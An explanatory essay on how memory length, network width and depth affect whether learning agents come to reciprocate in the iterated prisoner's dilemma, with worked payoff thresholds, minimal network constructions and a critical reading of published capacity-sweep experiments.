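# Varying memory, width and depth in agents that learn to cooperate

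## What the experiments vary and what counts as reciprocity

A social dilemma is a game in which each player gains by defecting, although all do better if all cooperate. The best-known example is the prisoner's dilemma, which has two players and two actions, cooperate and defect. In the iterated prisoner's dilemma, the same two players play repeatedly, so each can base its next move on what the other did earlier. Cooperation that depends on the other player's past behaviour is called reciprocity, or conditional cooperation, and is the main reason self-interested players might cooperate.

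Researchers have trained learning programs ("agents") on this game since the 1990s. Some agents learn to reciprocate, while others end up defecting in every round. Perhaps the defecting agents had too little memory, or too small a network, to learn to reciprocate. A capacity sweep tests this by training the same agent with several memory and network sizes and comparing its behaviour. The results need careful interpretation because they also depend on the payoffs, the learning rule and how reciprocity is defined.

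### The game and its discount condition

With the usual payoffs, two cooperators get R = 3 points each and two defectors get P = 1 each. If only one player defects, the defector gets T = 5 and the cooperator gets S = 0. In a single round, defection earns more whatever the other player does (5 instead of 3 against a cooperator, 1 instead of 0 against a defector), so two self-interested players end up with 1 point each when they could have had 3 each by cooperating.

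Repetition changes this only if the players care enough about later rounds. A point in the next round is worth δ points to them now, where the discount factor δ is a number between 0 and 1. One can also read δ as the probability of another round.

Tit-for-tat cooperates first and then copies the co-player's last move. Two tit-for-tat players are in equilibrium if neither can gain by changing strategy while the other keeps playing tit-for-tat. Because tit-for-tat reacts only to the last move, it is enough to check two alternatives, defecting forever and alternating between defecting and cooperating. Glynatsi, Nowak and Hilbe (2024), in *Conditional cooperation with longer memory*, prove a more general result for games without discounting. If the co-player reacts only to a player's last n moves, that player has a best reply that depends only on those same n moves.

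| Plan against tit-for-tat | Total discounted payoff | δ = 0.6 | δ = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | R/(1 − δ) | 7.5 | 15.0 |
| Always defect | T + δP/(1 − δ) | 6.5 | 9.0 |
| Alternate, defecting first | (T + δS)/(1 − δ²) | 7.8 | 13.9 |

Cooperation does at least as well as permanent defection when δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P), which is 1/2 here, and at least as well as alternation when δ ≥ (T − R)/(R − S), which is 2/3. Tit-for-tat is stable only if both conditions hold, so the discount factor δ must be at least 2/3. (The two thresholds can be equal. With payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0, the notes *Repeated Strategic Game* give 1/2 for both.) Below 2/3, there is no reason to expect a larger network to make tit-for-tat stable; if anything, it should be better at finding the profitable deviation. An experimenter who set δ at 0.6 could therefore get a flat curve for reasons unrelated to network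 size.

Other reciprocal strategies have different thresholds. Grim trigger, which cooperates until the first defection and then always defects, needs a discount factor of only 1/2, because a player who alternates against it gains nothing after the first round. Win-stay, lose-shift cooperates if both players made the same move last round and otherwise defects. *Self-Play Q-Learners Can Provably Collude in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Bertrand, Duque and colleagues, 2023) gives its condition as δ > (T − R)/(R − P). With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, the right-hand side is 1, so no admissible discount factor satisfies the condition, and an experimenter who hopes to see this strategy has to choose different payoffs.

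The condition of 2/3 for tit-for-tat covers only play that starts and stays cooperative. After one stray defection, two tit-for-tat players take turns punishing each other, and stray defections are common in training because learning agents try out moves at random. Kalai, Samet and Stanford (1988), in *A Note on Reactive Equilibria in the Discounted Prisoner's Dilemma*, showed that following tit-for-tat is the best reply after every history only if the payoffs and the discount factor satisfy certain equations exactly. Those equations imply T + S = R + P, but here T + S is 5 and R + P is 4, so no discount factor satisfies them.

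### How the agents learn

Q-learning keeps a running estimate, Q(s, a), of the total discounted payoff from taking action a in situation s and playing as well as possible afterwards. After each round the agent moves the estimate part of the way towards what it has just experienced:

Q(s, a) ← (1 − α) Q(s, a) + α [r + δ max Q(s′, a′)]

Here r is the payoff just received, s′ is the new situation, the maximum is taken over the actions a′ available there, and the learning rate α sets the size of the step. The agent usually picks the action with the higher estimate but occasionally explores by picking another. An agent that sees one past round faces four situations with two actions each, so its estimates fit in a table of eight numbers. When there are too many situations for a table, a neural network (a "deep Q-network") computes the estimates instead.

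At each update, a policy-gradient learner directly adjusts its probabilities of cooperating, or the network weights that produce them, in the direction that raises its expected payoff. Most agents have to estimate this direction from sampled play, so their estimates are noisy. Wolfe and Plotkin (2026), in *Multi-Agent Learning of Reactive Strategies in Iterated Games*, study an idealised version in which each learner follows the exact direction, calculated from a formula for long-run payoffs.

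Evolutionary search needs no gradient. Strategies in a population play one another, and the successful ones spread. In *Simple evolution drives direct reciprocity to maximum payoff in social dilemmas* (2026), for example, an individual due for an update sometimes mutates to a new strategy. Otherwise it picks another individual at random and is more likely to copy it the higher that individual's payoff is relative to its own.

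With any of these methods, the learning problem changes during training if the co-player is also learning. Waltman and Kaymak (2006), in *A Theoretical Analysis of Cooperative Behavior in Multi-agent Q-learning*, note that the proof that Q-learning finds the best strategy assumes an environment with fixed rules, and a learning co-player violates that assumption. While the co-player plays something like tit-for-tat, cooperating earns more reward than defecting (given a high enough δ). A few thousand rounds later the same co-player may defect most of the time, and an agent that still cooperates then loses reward. The deep Q-networks of Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, train on a constantly refreshed store of experience, so they learn from a mixture of the co-player's current and earlier behavior. A learning co-player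 complicates capacity sweeps in particular, because agents often train against copies of themselves. Enlarging the agent then enlarges its co-player as well, so the large agent has more capacity but also faces a different problem.

### What size means

Experimenters vary at least four things that they call size. One is the observation history, the number of past rounds, or frames in a video-like game, that the agent receives directly as input. An agent that sees n rounds can in principle play any memory-n strategy, one that depends only on both players' moves in the last n rounds. There are 4ⁿ possible histories of n rounds: 4 for one round, 16 for two and 64 for three. Tit-for-tat and win-stay, lose-shift are memory-1 strategies, and always-defect is memory-0.

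Recurrent memory is an internal state that the network carries from step to step, and its size is the number of values in that state. It can keep information from a round long after that round has dropped out of the input. Unlike the observation history, it holds nothing useful until the network learns what to write into it and how to read it back.

Width is the number of units in a layer, and depth is the number of layers. The default network of Leibo and colleagues has two hidden layers of 32 units. Extra units and layers let a network compute more complicated functions of its input and recurrent state, but they add no information, so a network that receives nothing about past rounds cannot reciprocate, however wide it is. The next section calculates how small a network can be and still reciprocate when it has that information.

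Training span, or how far back the learning signal reaches, is easy to confuse with these. Engineers commonly save computation when training a recurrent network by passing the error signal back through a limited number of steps. Suppose the limit is 20 steps and the recurrent state has room for 100 rounds. The training signal then gives the network no direct credit for retaining a defection from 50 rounds ago, and enlarging the state further will not help. The span is part of the training procedure, not the architecture. An experimenter who lengthens it while enlarging the state cannot tell which change made the difference.

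### Cooperation rate and reciprocity

Most studies report a cooperation rate, the share of moves that are cooperative. In games where players move around a map and no single move counts as cooperation, studies use a graded measure of behaviour instead. The cooperation rate is a poor guide to reciprocity, as two toy agents illustrate. One always cooperates and the other plays tit-for-tat, and each is tested against its own copy and then against a player that always defects.

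| | Always cooperate | Tit-for-tat |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperation rate against its own copy | 100% | 100% |
| Cooperation rate over 100 rounds against always-defect | 100% | 1% |
| P(C after the co-player's C) | 1 | 1 |
| P(C after the co-player's D) | 1 | 0 |
| Difference | 0 | 1 |

In self-play nothing separates them. Against a defector one of them gives in for ever and the other stops after a single round.

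Real learners can also cooperate without reciprocating. Waltman and Kaymak trained pairs of Q-learners that had no memory of past rounds and so could not reciprocate. With payoffs of 10, 9, 1 and 0 and a learning rate of 0.2, both agents were cooperating at the end of all 50 runs. This happened because their exploration rule made the chance of trying the worse-looking action shrink exponentially with the gap between the two actions' estimated values. Both agents must try cooperation at once to leave mutual defection, but the gap there is only 1 point. One agent trying defection is enough to break up mutual cooperation, but the gap there is 8 points, so this almost never happens. When Waltman and Kaymak switched to a rule that ignores the gap, cooperation fell from 50 runs to 30 at a learning rate of 0.2, and from 50 to none at a learning rate of 1. A sweep that recorded only cooperation rates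 would miss that the first agents were not reciprocating.

A better measure, in the last row of the table, is P(C after the co-player's C) minus P(C after the co-player's D). Wolfe and Plotkin call this the degree of reciprocity, or "contingency" for short. It is 1 for tit-for-tat and 0 for both always-cooperate and always-defect. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) computes it from a record of play by sorting consecutive pairs of rounds by the co-player's move in the earlier round. But if two agents always cooperate with each other, the record contains no defections, so the second probability can't be estimated from it.

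For that reason it is better to freeze the trained agent and play it against fixed co-players. *Identifying Cooperative Personalities in Multi-agent Contexts through Personality Steering with Representation Engineering* (2025) uses an opponent that always cooperates, one that always defects, and one that defects at random with probability 0.3, 0.5 or 0.7. The random opponent is especially useful because it both cooperates and defects, and its moves do not depend on the agent's.

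That independence matters because an agent can score high on contingency while ignoring its co-player. An agent that simply repeats its own last move, with an occasional random switch, does this against tit-for-tat. Tit-for-tat copies the agent one round later, so the agent's moves nearly always match what its co-player has just done, and the measured contingency is close to 1. Han, Huynh and colleagues (2026) found a similar tendency in *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages*, where five commercial language models played copies of themselves. The models' choices generally depended more on their own previous move than on their partner's.

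Contingency can also fail to detect reciprocity. Win-stay, lose-shift scores exactly 0 against a random co-player, although it responds to the co-player's move in every round. After cooperating, it rewards cooperation and punishes defection, but after defecting it does the reverse, so the two effects cancel. Reporting the probability of cooperation separately for each of the four combinations of the two players' last moves avoids this problem, though four probabilities may be too few for an agent with a longer memory.

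### Capacity and learnability

Suppose a sweep measures all this properly, and the small agent defects while the large one reciprocates. The small agent may lack the capacity to represent reciprocity, or training may not have found it, which is a problem of learnability. Capacity is the set of behaviours an agent's architecture can represent, and learnability is how likely a given training procedure is to reach one of those behaviours. Larger networks are often easier to train, so more reciprocity in larger agents could come from greater capacity or better learnability.

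Agents can fail to learn a strategy that they can represent. Each learner in Wolfe and Plotkin's model has two adjustable numbers, the probabilities of cooperating after the co-player cooperates and after it defects, which are enough to represent tit-for-tat. Cooperating lowers a player's payoff by c and raises the other player's by b. The gradient therefore favours cooperation only if the co-player's probability of cooperating is higher after cooperation than after defection by more than c/b, which they set at 1/2. Starting from random strategies, 2,500 learners with identical learning rates all ended up defecting. When learning rates instead ranged from 0.01 to 0.39 around the same average, with agents of the same size, the population settled on a forgiving version of tit-for-tat and earned nearly the best possible collective payoff. The slow learners had kept their high reciprocity long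 enough to benefit from it.

Bertrand and colleagues find a similar contrast in a Q-learner that sees one past round and keeps a table of eight numbers. The agent starts out defecting and does not explore. As it keeps defecting, its estimate for defection approaches P/(1 − δ). It defects for ever if its initial estimate for cooperating after mutual defection is below that level. If the initial estimate is above it, the agent eventually tries cooperation, and it ends at win-stay, lose-shift under suitable payoffs and further conditions on the starting values. The same table could hold tit-for-tat, but Bertrand and colleagues note that tit-for-tat is not stable for Q-learning in self-play, so a larger table would not address the reason it is absent.

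## How much memory and how many units reciprocity needs

Writing down weights that play a strategy is enough to show that an architecture has the capacity for it, while showing that it lacks the capacity requires a proof that no weights would work. For the well-known reciprocal strategies, both arguments are short and the networks are tiny.

Here, x is the agent's own last move and y is the co-player's, with cooperation coded as +1 and defection as −1. A threshold unit multiplies each input by a weight, adds the results and a constant (the bias), and outputs cooperation if the total is positive. Pairs of moves list the agent's first, so CD means that the agent cooperated and the co-player defected.

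### Three strategies as networks

Tit-for-tat needs one weight. With a weight of 1 on y and no other weights, the total is +1 after the co-player cooperates and −1 after it defects. Setting y to +1 before the first round makes the agent open with cooperation.

Win-stay, lose-shift cooperates when x and y are equal. Suppose a single threshold unit with weights w and v and bias b could play it. It would have to satisfy four inequalities:

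| Last round | Next move | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| CC | C | w + v + b > 0 |
| DD | C | −w − v + b > 0 |
| CD | D | w − v + b ≤ 0 |
| DC | D | −w + v + b ≤ 0 |

Adding the first two inequalities gives 2b > 0, and adding the last two gives 2b ≤ 0, so no such unit exists. A Q-network without a hidden layer fails for the same reason, because the difference between its estimates for the two actions is also a weighted sum.

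A hidden layer of two ReLU units solves the problem. A ReLU unit outputs its total if that is positive and 0 otherwise. The network computes ReLU(x + y) + ReLU(−x − y) − 1:

| Last round | ReLU(x + y) | ReLU(−x − y) | Total | Next move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CC | 2 | 0 | 1 | C |
| DD | 0 | 2 | 1 | C |
| CD | 0 | 0 | −1 | D |
| DC | 0 | 0 | −1 | D |

One hidden ReLU unit would not be enough here. The output would depend on a single weighted sum and could only rise with it or only fall with it, so the four inequalities would apply again. If the inputs also connect directly to the output, one unit is enough, because 2·ReLU(x + y) − (x + y) − 1 gives the same four totals.

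An agent playing grim trigger has to remember a defection forever, and one self-connected unit can do that. Let y(t) be the co-player's move in round t, with +1 for cooperation and −1 for defection. The unit's state h starts at +1 and is updated by h(t) = sign(h(t−1) + y(t) − 1). The agent cooperates as long as h is +1. While h is +1, the sum inside the sign function is +1 after cooperation and −1 after defection, so the first defection flips h to −1. After that, the sum is always −1 or −3, so h never flips back.

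An agent that sees its own last move can play grim trigger without recurrent memory, because that move already shows whether punishment has begun. It replaces h with its last move x and cooperates if x + y − 1 is positive, which happens only after CC. If the agent defects once while exploring, that defection starts the punishment in the version that uses x but not in the one that uses h.

The sign function has zero slope almost everywhere, so gradient training needs a smooth replacement such as h(t) = tanh(k(h(t−1) + y(t) − 1)). Whether this one-unit network's memory of a defection lasts then depends on the weights that training finds. With k = 2, the state after a defection settles near −0.96 and stays there through any number of later cooperations. With k = 1/2, the state at least halves with each cooperation, and after 50 rounds its magnitude is below 10⁻¹⁵.

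### What a missing hidden layer costs

Lacking the capacity for win-stay, lose-shift does not mean lacking the capacity for reciprocity. Suppose two copies of an agent play each other and each plays the wrong move in 1% of rounds, as an exploring agent might. The long-run cooperation rates follow from the probabilities of moving between the four outcomes:

| Strategy of both players | Hidden units needed | Cooperation rate |
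|---|---|---|
| Cooperate only after CC (grim trigger) | 0 | 1.5% |
| Tit-for-tat | 0 | 50% |
| Win-stay, lose-shift | 2 | 97% |
| Generous tit-for-tat | 0 | 97% |

Grim trigger almost never recovers from an error, because both players must err at the same time to return to cooperation. Win-stay, lose-shift recovers in two rounds. Based on the first three rows, cooperation should jump when the network gains its second hidden unit.

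Generous tit-for-tat, in the last row, needs no such jump. In this example it cooperates with probability 0.99 after cooperation (the 1% of errors is already included) and 1/3 after defection. A policy-gradient agent can play it with a weight of 2.64 on y and a bias of 1.95, if its output unit converts the total into a probability with the logistic function. A Q-learner that always picks the action with the higher estimate cannot randomise like this. The same width sweep could therefore show a threshold with one learning method but not the other.

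### How the coding of the input changes the minimum

If the experimenter supplies the product xy as an extra input, win-stay, lose-shift no longer needs hidden units. The product is +1 after CC and DD and −1 after CD and DC, so a weight of 1 on it is enough. Four on-off inputs, one for each outcome, also work because each outcome then has its own weight, much like a row in a Q-learning table.

An agent might instead receive only its last payoff. If the possible payoffs are 5, 3, 1 and 0, a payoff of 5 or 3 means the co-player cooperated, so tit-for-tat needs only one threshold, at 2. Win-stay, lose-shift has to cooperate after 3 and 1 but defect after 5 and 0. One threshold cannot separate the middle two values from the outer two, so win-stay, lose-shift again needs a hidden layer.

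With pixel input, the network must also recognise what the co-player has done, and in the video-like games of Leibo and colleagues the relevant behaviour may extend over many frames. A network too small to recognise that behaviour cannot reciprocate, although the rule for reciprocating may need only one weight. A size threshold in a pixel-based sweep could therefore reflect the size needed for vision rather than the size needed for reciprocity. Feeding the co-player's last move directly to the small network would help to distinguish these, as would loading constructed weights for the strategy as a control.

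### How fast the number of strategies grows

A deterministic memory-n strategy assigns one of two moves to each of the 4ⁿ histories, so there are 2 to the power 4ⁿ such strategies, ignoring the opening moves (Ueda 2021, *Memory-two strategies forming symmetric mutual reinforcement learning equilibrium*). The last column below shows how many of these strategies a single threshold unit can play when it reads both players' moves from all n rounds.

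| Rounds seen | Histories | Deterministic strategies | Playable by one threshold unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 16 | 14 |
| 2 | 16 | 65,536 | 1,882 |
| 3 | 64 | about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ | 15,028,134 |

With one round of memory, a single unit can play every strategy except win-stay, lose-shift and its opposite, which cooperates only if the two players' last moves differed. With three rounds, it can play fewer than one in a trillion of the possible strategies.

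Longer memory is less demanding than these numbers suggest, because many useful reciprocal strategies are simple. Tit-for-two-tats, which defects only after two defections in a row, needs one threshold unit with a weight of 1 on each of the co-player's last two moves and a bias of 1. Glynatsi and colleagues derive a more general family of strategies for the donation game, in which a cooperator pays a cost c to give the other player a benefit b. Without discounting, full cooperation is an equilibrium if both players always cooperate when the other's last n moves were all cooperative, and lower their probability of cooperating by at least c/(nb) for each defection among those moves. If b is twice c and n is 3, the highest permitted probabilities are 1, 5/6, 2/3 and 1/2. They fall in equal steps, so one linear unit with three equal weights and a bias can produce them. Each extra round of memory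 adds one weight to the network these strategies need, while the number of possible strategies grows much faster, which is a reason to expect search to become a problem before capacity does.

### When longer memory brings no extra payoff

Against one fixed co-player that remembers a single round, an agent gains nothing by remembering more than one round itself. Press and Dyson (2012), in *Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent*, prove this for an indefinitely repeated game scored by average payoff per round. For any long-memory strategy, there is a memory-one strategy that gives both players the same scores. After each outcome of the last round, the memory-one strategy cooperates with the long-memory strategy's average probability of cooperating over all longer histories that end in that outcome, weighted by how often they occur. Because the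 co-player's next move depends only on the last round, this averaging leaves all four outcomes as frequent as before.

Suppose an agent plays tit-for-two-tats against a co-player that cooperates at random half the time. The agent cooperates in 3/4 of rounds, and so does the equivalent memory-one strategy. That strategy always cooperates after the co-player cooperates. After the co-player defects, it cooperates with probability 2/3 if it cooperated in the last round and never if it defected, because it would have defected only if the co-player had also defected in the round before last.

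Later work relaxes the assumptions. *Payoff equivalence and complete strategy spaces of direct reciprocity* (LaPorte, Hilbe and colleagues, 2026) extends the result to discounted games. *Should I remember more than you?* (Levínský, Neyman and Zelený) shows that against a co-player that uses only the last n rounds, there is always a best reply that uses only those n rounds, with or without discounting. So in a memory sweep against a fixed memory-one co-player, observing more than one past round does not raise the best attainable payoff.

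Giving an agent more memory should often make no difference to how much it cooperates, even starting from zero rounds. In *Can I afford to remember less than you?*, Lesigang, Hilbe and Glynatsi (2025) consider a co-player that reacts only to the agent's last n moves, in games without discounting where T + S = R + P. The agent then has a best reply that depends only on its own last n − 1 moves. Tit-for-tat reacts only to the agent's last move, so the agent has a best reply that needs no memory. The usual payoffs do not satisfy the equation, but always cooperating is still a best reply to tit-for-tat without discounting. It earns 3 points per round, against 2.5 for alternating between cooperation and defection and 1 for always defecting. Agents trained against tit-for-tat could therefore cooperate fully at every size without reciprocating.

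The theorems concern which payoffs are possible and don't show how easily training reaches them. LaPorte and colleagues make a similar point about evolution, where random memory-one and memory-two mutants can have different distributions of payoffs even though the range of possible payoffs is the same.

Whether cooperation is stable also depends on whose moves the agent sees. In one of LaPorte and colleagues' examples, with b = 3 and c = 1, each player sees only the other's last two moves. Both always cooperate after two cooperations, cooperate with probability 0.85 after one, and never cooperate after two defections. Each earns 2 points per round, and no strategy that sees only the co-player's last two moves earns more against this strategy. A player that sees its own moves instead can alternate between cooperation and defection and earn 2.05. Adding an agent's own moves to its input could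 therefore destabilise cooperation even if the agent remembers no more rounds than before.

### When a second round helps

The equivalent memory-one strategy is tailored to one co-player, so an agent that meets several may need a longer memory. *Using a theory of mind to find best responses to memory-one strategies* (2019) reports that optimised strategies with longer memory can outperform memory-one strategies when they face several co-players.

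A memory-one strategy cannot get the best long-run average against each of always-cooperate, always-defect and tit-for-tat if nothing in the agent's input identifies the opponent. With the usual payoffs, those averages are 5, 1 and 3. To average 5 against always-cooperate, the agent must keep defecting after DC (it defected and the opponent cooperated). To average 1 against always-defect, it must keep defecting after DD. With those two rules, one defection against tit-for-tat leads to DC and then to permanent mutual defection. The agent can therefore average 3 against tit-for-tat only by opening with cooperation and never defecting after CC, but then it never starts to exploit always-cooperate.

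A memory-two strategy earns all three averages. It defects in the first two rounds. After that, it defects if the last two rounds were both DC or both DD, and cooperates otherwise. Against tit-for-tat, the first two rounds are DC and then DD, so the agent switches to cooperation for good. It earns more than tit-for-tat but cooperates with only one of the three co-players, while tit-for-tat cooperates with two. In a sweep, the cooperation rate could therefore fall as the agent gets better at telling co-players apart.

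In self-play, the co-player changes along with the strategy. *From extortion to generosity, the evolution of zero-determinant strategies* (2013) notes that a long-memory strategy's payoff against itself may depend on its memory capacity, even though a memory-one opponent cannot distinguish the strategy from a memory-one strategy.

Murase and Baek (2023), in *Grouping promotes both partnership and rivalry with long memory in direct reciprocity*, identify a class of strategies that requires at least two rounds of memory. These "friendly rivals" cooperate fully with their own copies and never let a co-player earn more than they do. The result covers deterministic strategies in an undiscounted donation game where players occasionally make the wrong move. Those errors rule out tit-for-tat. No co-player can beat it, but after an error, it and its copy retaliate in alternating rounds. Win-stay,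 lose-shift recovers from errors, but always-defect exploits it in every second round.

Friendly rivals make up 1.2 × 10⁻⁴ of memory-two strategies and 3.8 × 10⁻⁷ of memory-three strategies, which is about 8 and about 7 trillion strategies respectively, given the totals above. There are far more of them at memory three, but a randomly chosen strategy is about 300 times less likely to be one. Some are still simple. *Five rules for friendly rivalry in direct reciprocity* singles out a memory-three strategy called CAPRI because it can be described in plain language. The threshold at two rounds would matter in a sweep only if training favoured being unbeatable. Ordinary reward does not, since it depends only on the agent's own payoff and not on how that compares with the co-player's.

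Longer memory does not rule out mutual defection. Ueda studies two players who take turns learning the best reply to each other. Among deterministic memory-one strategies, only grim trigger, win-stay, lose-shift and always-defect can be the best reply to themselves after every history, and so form an equilibrium when both players use them. Ueda proves that these equilibria remain equilibria when both players learn with longer memory. Agents that settle on always-defect with one round of memory can therefore also do so with ten, and cooperation can stay at zero as memory grows even when the agents have ample capacity.

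### When more capacity can undermine cooperation

If both players know the number of rounds, both defect in the last one because no later round remains in which cooperation could be rewarded. They then have no reason to cooperate in the round before it, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. Neyman showed in *Bounded complexity justifies cooperation in the finitely repeated prisoners' dilemma* (1985) that players can still cooperate if the complexity of their strategies is limited.

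According to *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011), cooperation is an equilibrium in a game of N rounds if the players are finite automata with at least 2 but fewer than N states. A finite automaton is a machine that has a fixed number of internal states and switches between them in response to the co-player's moves. Grim trigger needs two states, one for cooperating and one for punishing.

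Defecting only at the end requires counting rounds. While both players cooperate, an automaton receives the same input every round, so once it returns to an earlier state it repeats the same cycle. If it has k states and ever defects first, it must do so by round k. In a 10-round game with the usual payoffs against grim trigger, defecting only in round 10 gains 2 points. Starting in round 9 gains 2 and then loses 2, for no net gain, and starting earlier gives a net loss. With up to 9 states, then, neither player can gain by departing from grim trigger, but with 10 states a player can.

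Other equilibria exist well beyond that size. *Computer Science and Game Theory*, a survey, states Neyman's theorem roughly as follows: in a game of n rounds, if both automata have between √n and n² states, there is an equilibrium in which each player averages more than 2.5 points per round, where full cooperation would give 3. But *Game Theory with Costly Computation* (2008) objects that such equilibria require complex strategies and large automata, which makes them a poor explanation of why people cooperate. *Time and the Prisoner's Dilemma* adds that they usually rely on a pattern of play so complicated that following it uses all of the machine's states, and that noise destroys the pattern. Learning agents add noise when they explore, so they seem unlikely to find or keep these equilibria. The simple equilibrium, in which two grim triggers have too few states to count the rounds, is the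 better guide to a sweep.

An agent can need far fewer units than states. Seven binary units have 128 joint states, enough to number 100 rounds, although wiring them up as a counter takes further units. A single linear unit that adds 1 every round can also count to 100. An agent without recurrent memory needs an observation history of N − 1 rounds to recognise round N, but if its input includes the round number, one weight and a bias are enough. With fixed-length episodes, cooperation could therefore fall as the agent grows, even at a very small size. If every round instead has the same chance of being the last, counting gives the agent no advantage.

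## Experiments on how many past rounds the agent sees

Published experiments have found both more and less cooperation when agents see more past rounds. Where cooperation falls, a lack of capacity cannot be the reason, because an agent that sees more rounds can ignore the older ones and still use any strategy it could use before.

*Multiagent reinforcement learning in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Sandholm and Crites, 1996) compared Q-learners that differed in how many past rounds they saw, whether they used a lookup table or a recurrent neural network, and how long they explored. All of them learned to play optimally against tit-for-tat, but they had difficulty against another Q-learner because it kept changing and did not start with a policy that encouraged cooperation. The agents that did best saw many past rounds, used lookup tables and explored for a long time.

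Always cooperating can be optimal against tit-for-tat and needs no memory, so the agents' success there does not show that they could reciprocate. Tables did better than recurrent networks, even though a recurrent network can in theory retain something from any earlier round and a table only covers the rounds in its window. This suggests that the difficulty lay in training rather than in how much the agents could remember.

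### Why a longer window is harder to learn from

A lookup table has a separate row for every history, so what the agent learns in one row does not carry over to the others. If the agent sees n past rounds, the table has 4ⁿ rows, and the agent has to learn them all from a fixed amount of play.

A Q-learner that plays 100,000 rounds and picks a random move in 10% of them will play the move with the lower estimated value in 5% of rounds. With a learning rate of 0.1, each update keeps 90% of the old estimate.

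| Rounds seen | Histories | Average visits per history | Average tries of the lower-rated move | Starting value left in that move's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 25,000 | 1,250 | almost none |
| 2 | 16 | 6,250 | about 310 | almost none |
| 3 | 64 | about 1,560 | 78 | under 0.1% |
| 5 | 1,024 | 98 | 5 | about 60% |
| 8 | 65,536 | 1.5 | 0.08 | about 99% |

When the agent sees five past rounds, its estimate for the lower-rated move is still mostly its initial value. Bertrand and colleagues found that initial values determined whether an agent ended up defecting forever or playing win-stay, lose-shift. Comparing long memory windows may therefore measure the effect of initial values more than the effect of memory. The five-round agent would need 25.6 million rounds of training to visit each history as often as the one-round agent does.

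These averages overstate how often agents see the histories that matter most to cooperation. Suppose two agents each cooperate independently in 5% of rounds and defect in the rest. Mutual cooperation then occurs about 250 times in 100,000 rounds, which gives an agent with a one-round window 250 chances to learn how to respond to it. With a two-round window, those 250 occasions are split among four histories, depending on the round before. The history in which both agents cooperated twice in a row occurs only 0.6 times on average.

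Showing the agent only the co-player's moves cuts the number of histories from 4ⁿ to 2ⁿ, so with five rounds it visits each one about 3,100 times. But the agent can then no longer play win-stay, lose-shift, which depends on its own last move. A neural network can also help because it uses the same weights for every history, so what it learns from one can carry over to others. The visit counts therefore apply to tables, but only loosely to networks.

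All of this is consistent with the advantage Sandholm and Crites found for longer windows. When the window grows from one round to three, the agent still visits the table's entries many times, and longer exploration makes it try the lower-rated move more often.

### Longer windows when agents choose their partners

Ren and Zeng (2024), in *Enhancing Cooperation through Selective Interaction and Long-term Experiences in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, found that a population of 900 deep Q-learners cooperated more when each agent saw more past rounds. The agents sit on a square grid with four neighbours each. In every round, each agent uses one network to choose which neighbours it is willing to play with and another to choose whether to cooperate. Two neighbours play only if both are willing, and an agent makes the same move against everyone it plays. An agent's reward is 1 for mutual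 cooperation, b for defecting against a cooperator, and 0 otherwise. Each run lasted 60,000 steps, and Ren and Zeng repeated each experiment five times.

Agents that saw only the last round had a cooperation rate of 0.64 at b = 1.20 but only 0.19 at b = 1.22. This drop is the effect of a slightly greater temptation on agents with short memories, not of taking memory away. The effect of memory appears when b stays the same and the window changes. The table gives the share of neighbouring pairs in which both agents cooperated:

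| Payoff b for defecting alone | 1 round seen | 2 rounds seen | 4 rounds seen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.20 | 52% | 87% | 98% |
| 1.22 | 13% | 61% | 97% |
| 1.24 | 1% | 27% | 63% |

The window at which cooperation appears depends on the payoffs. Two rounds seem nearly enough in the first row, while even four seem too few in the last, although an agent with a given window can represent the same strategies in every row. The window at which cooperation appears is therefore not the minimum that an agent needs to represent reciprocity.

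(At b = 1.26 the published figures conflict. The supplement reports that both agents cooperated in 57% of pairs with four rounds of memory, but the main text gives an overall cooperation rate of 0.294. On this grid, the share of cooperating pairs cannot exceed the share of cooperators, so the two figures cannot describe the same stage of the same runs.)

The comparison also changes the reward and the size of the network. Ren and Zeng set the memory length through a weight that also enters the reward, which is a weighted average of the current payoff and earlier ones. With a weight of 0, the reward is just the current payoff. With a weight of 0.6 and four past rounds, the current payoff makes up about 43% of it. (By the rule they state, a weight of 0.6 should give ten rounds, but they report four.) The network grows because the part that chooses between cooperation and defection receives 10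 numbers per round. Going from one round to four raises the number of connection weights into its 32 first-layer units from 320 to 1,280.

Ren and Zeng attribute the extra cooperation to better partner choice. Their figures fit this explanation at b = 1.20. With one round of memory, neighbours were willing to play with cooperators 86% of the time and with defectors 77% of the time. With four rounds, the figures were 90% and 55%. At b = 1.24, however, the gap narrowed from 13 percentage points with one round (74% and 61%) to 9 with four (86% and 77%). The agents with longer memory were no better at distinguishing cooperators from defectors on this measure, yet the share of cooperating pairs rose from 1% to 63%. Better partner choice is probably not the whole explanation, and the altered reward may be part of it.

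Memory also did little without partner choice. When Ren and Zeng removed partner choice, the cooperation rate at b = 1.20 was 0.18, compared with 0.98 for the full model. One likely reason is that an agent must make the same move against all its neighbours, so it can respond to a particular defector only by refusing to play. Without that option, it can do much less with what it remembers.

A cleaner version of the sweep would use the same reward and a four-round input for every agent, with the older rounds blanked out for the short-memory agents. The networks would then be the same size, and only the available information would differ.

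### Longer memory in evolving populations

Evolutionary simulations that calculate payoffs exactly avoid the problem of scarce visits. Glynatsi and colleagues ran such simulations for strategies that react to the co-player's last one, two or three moves. Each simulation starts with 100 defectors playing the donation game, with a benefit twice the cost. One individual switches to a strategy with random cooperation probabilities, which either spreads to the whole population or dies out before the next new strategy appears. Each simulation repeats this step ten million times for one or two rounds of memory, and twenty million times for three.

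Longer memory increased cooperation when strategies could react to the exact sequence of the co-player's moves, but made almost no difference when they could react only to how many of those moves were cooperative. In both cases, cooperation rates were high only when the population evolved "partner" strategies, which never defect first and leave the co-player with nothing to gain from defecting.

Partners become slightly rarer among random strategies as memory grows. Glynatsi and colleagues count a strategy as a partner if it meets the equilibrium conditions and cooperates with a probability of at least 95% after full cooperation. By that standard, about 2.5% of random one-round strategies are partners. Among strategies that react to sequences, the share is 2.2% with two rounds of memory and roughly 2% with three. Among counting strategies, it is 1.9% with two rounds and 1.4% with three. Random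 discovery alone therefore cannot explain why cooperation rises with memory among strategies that react to sequences.

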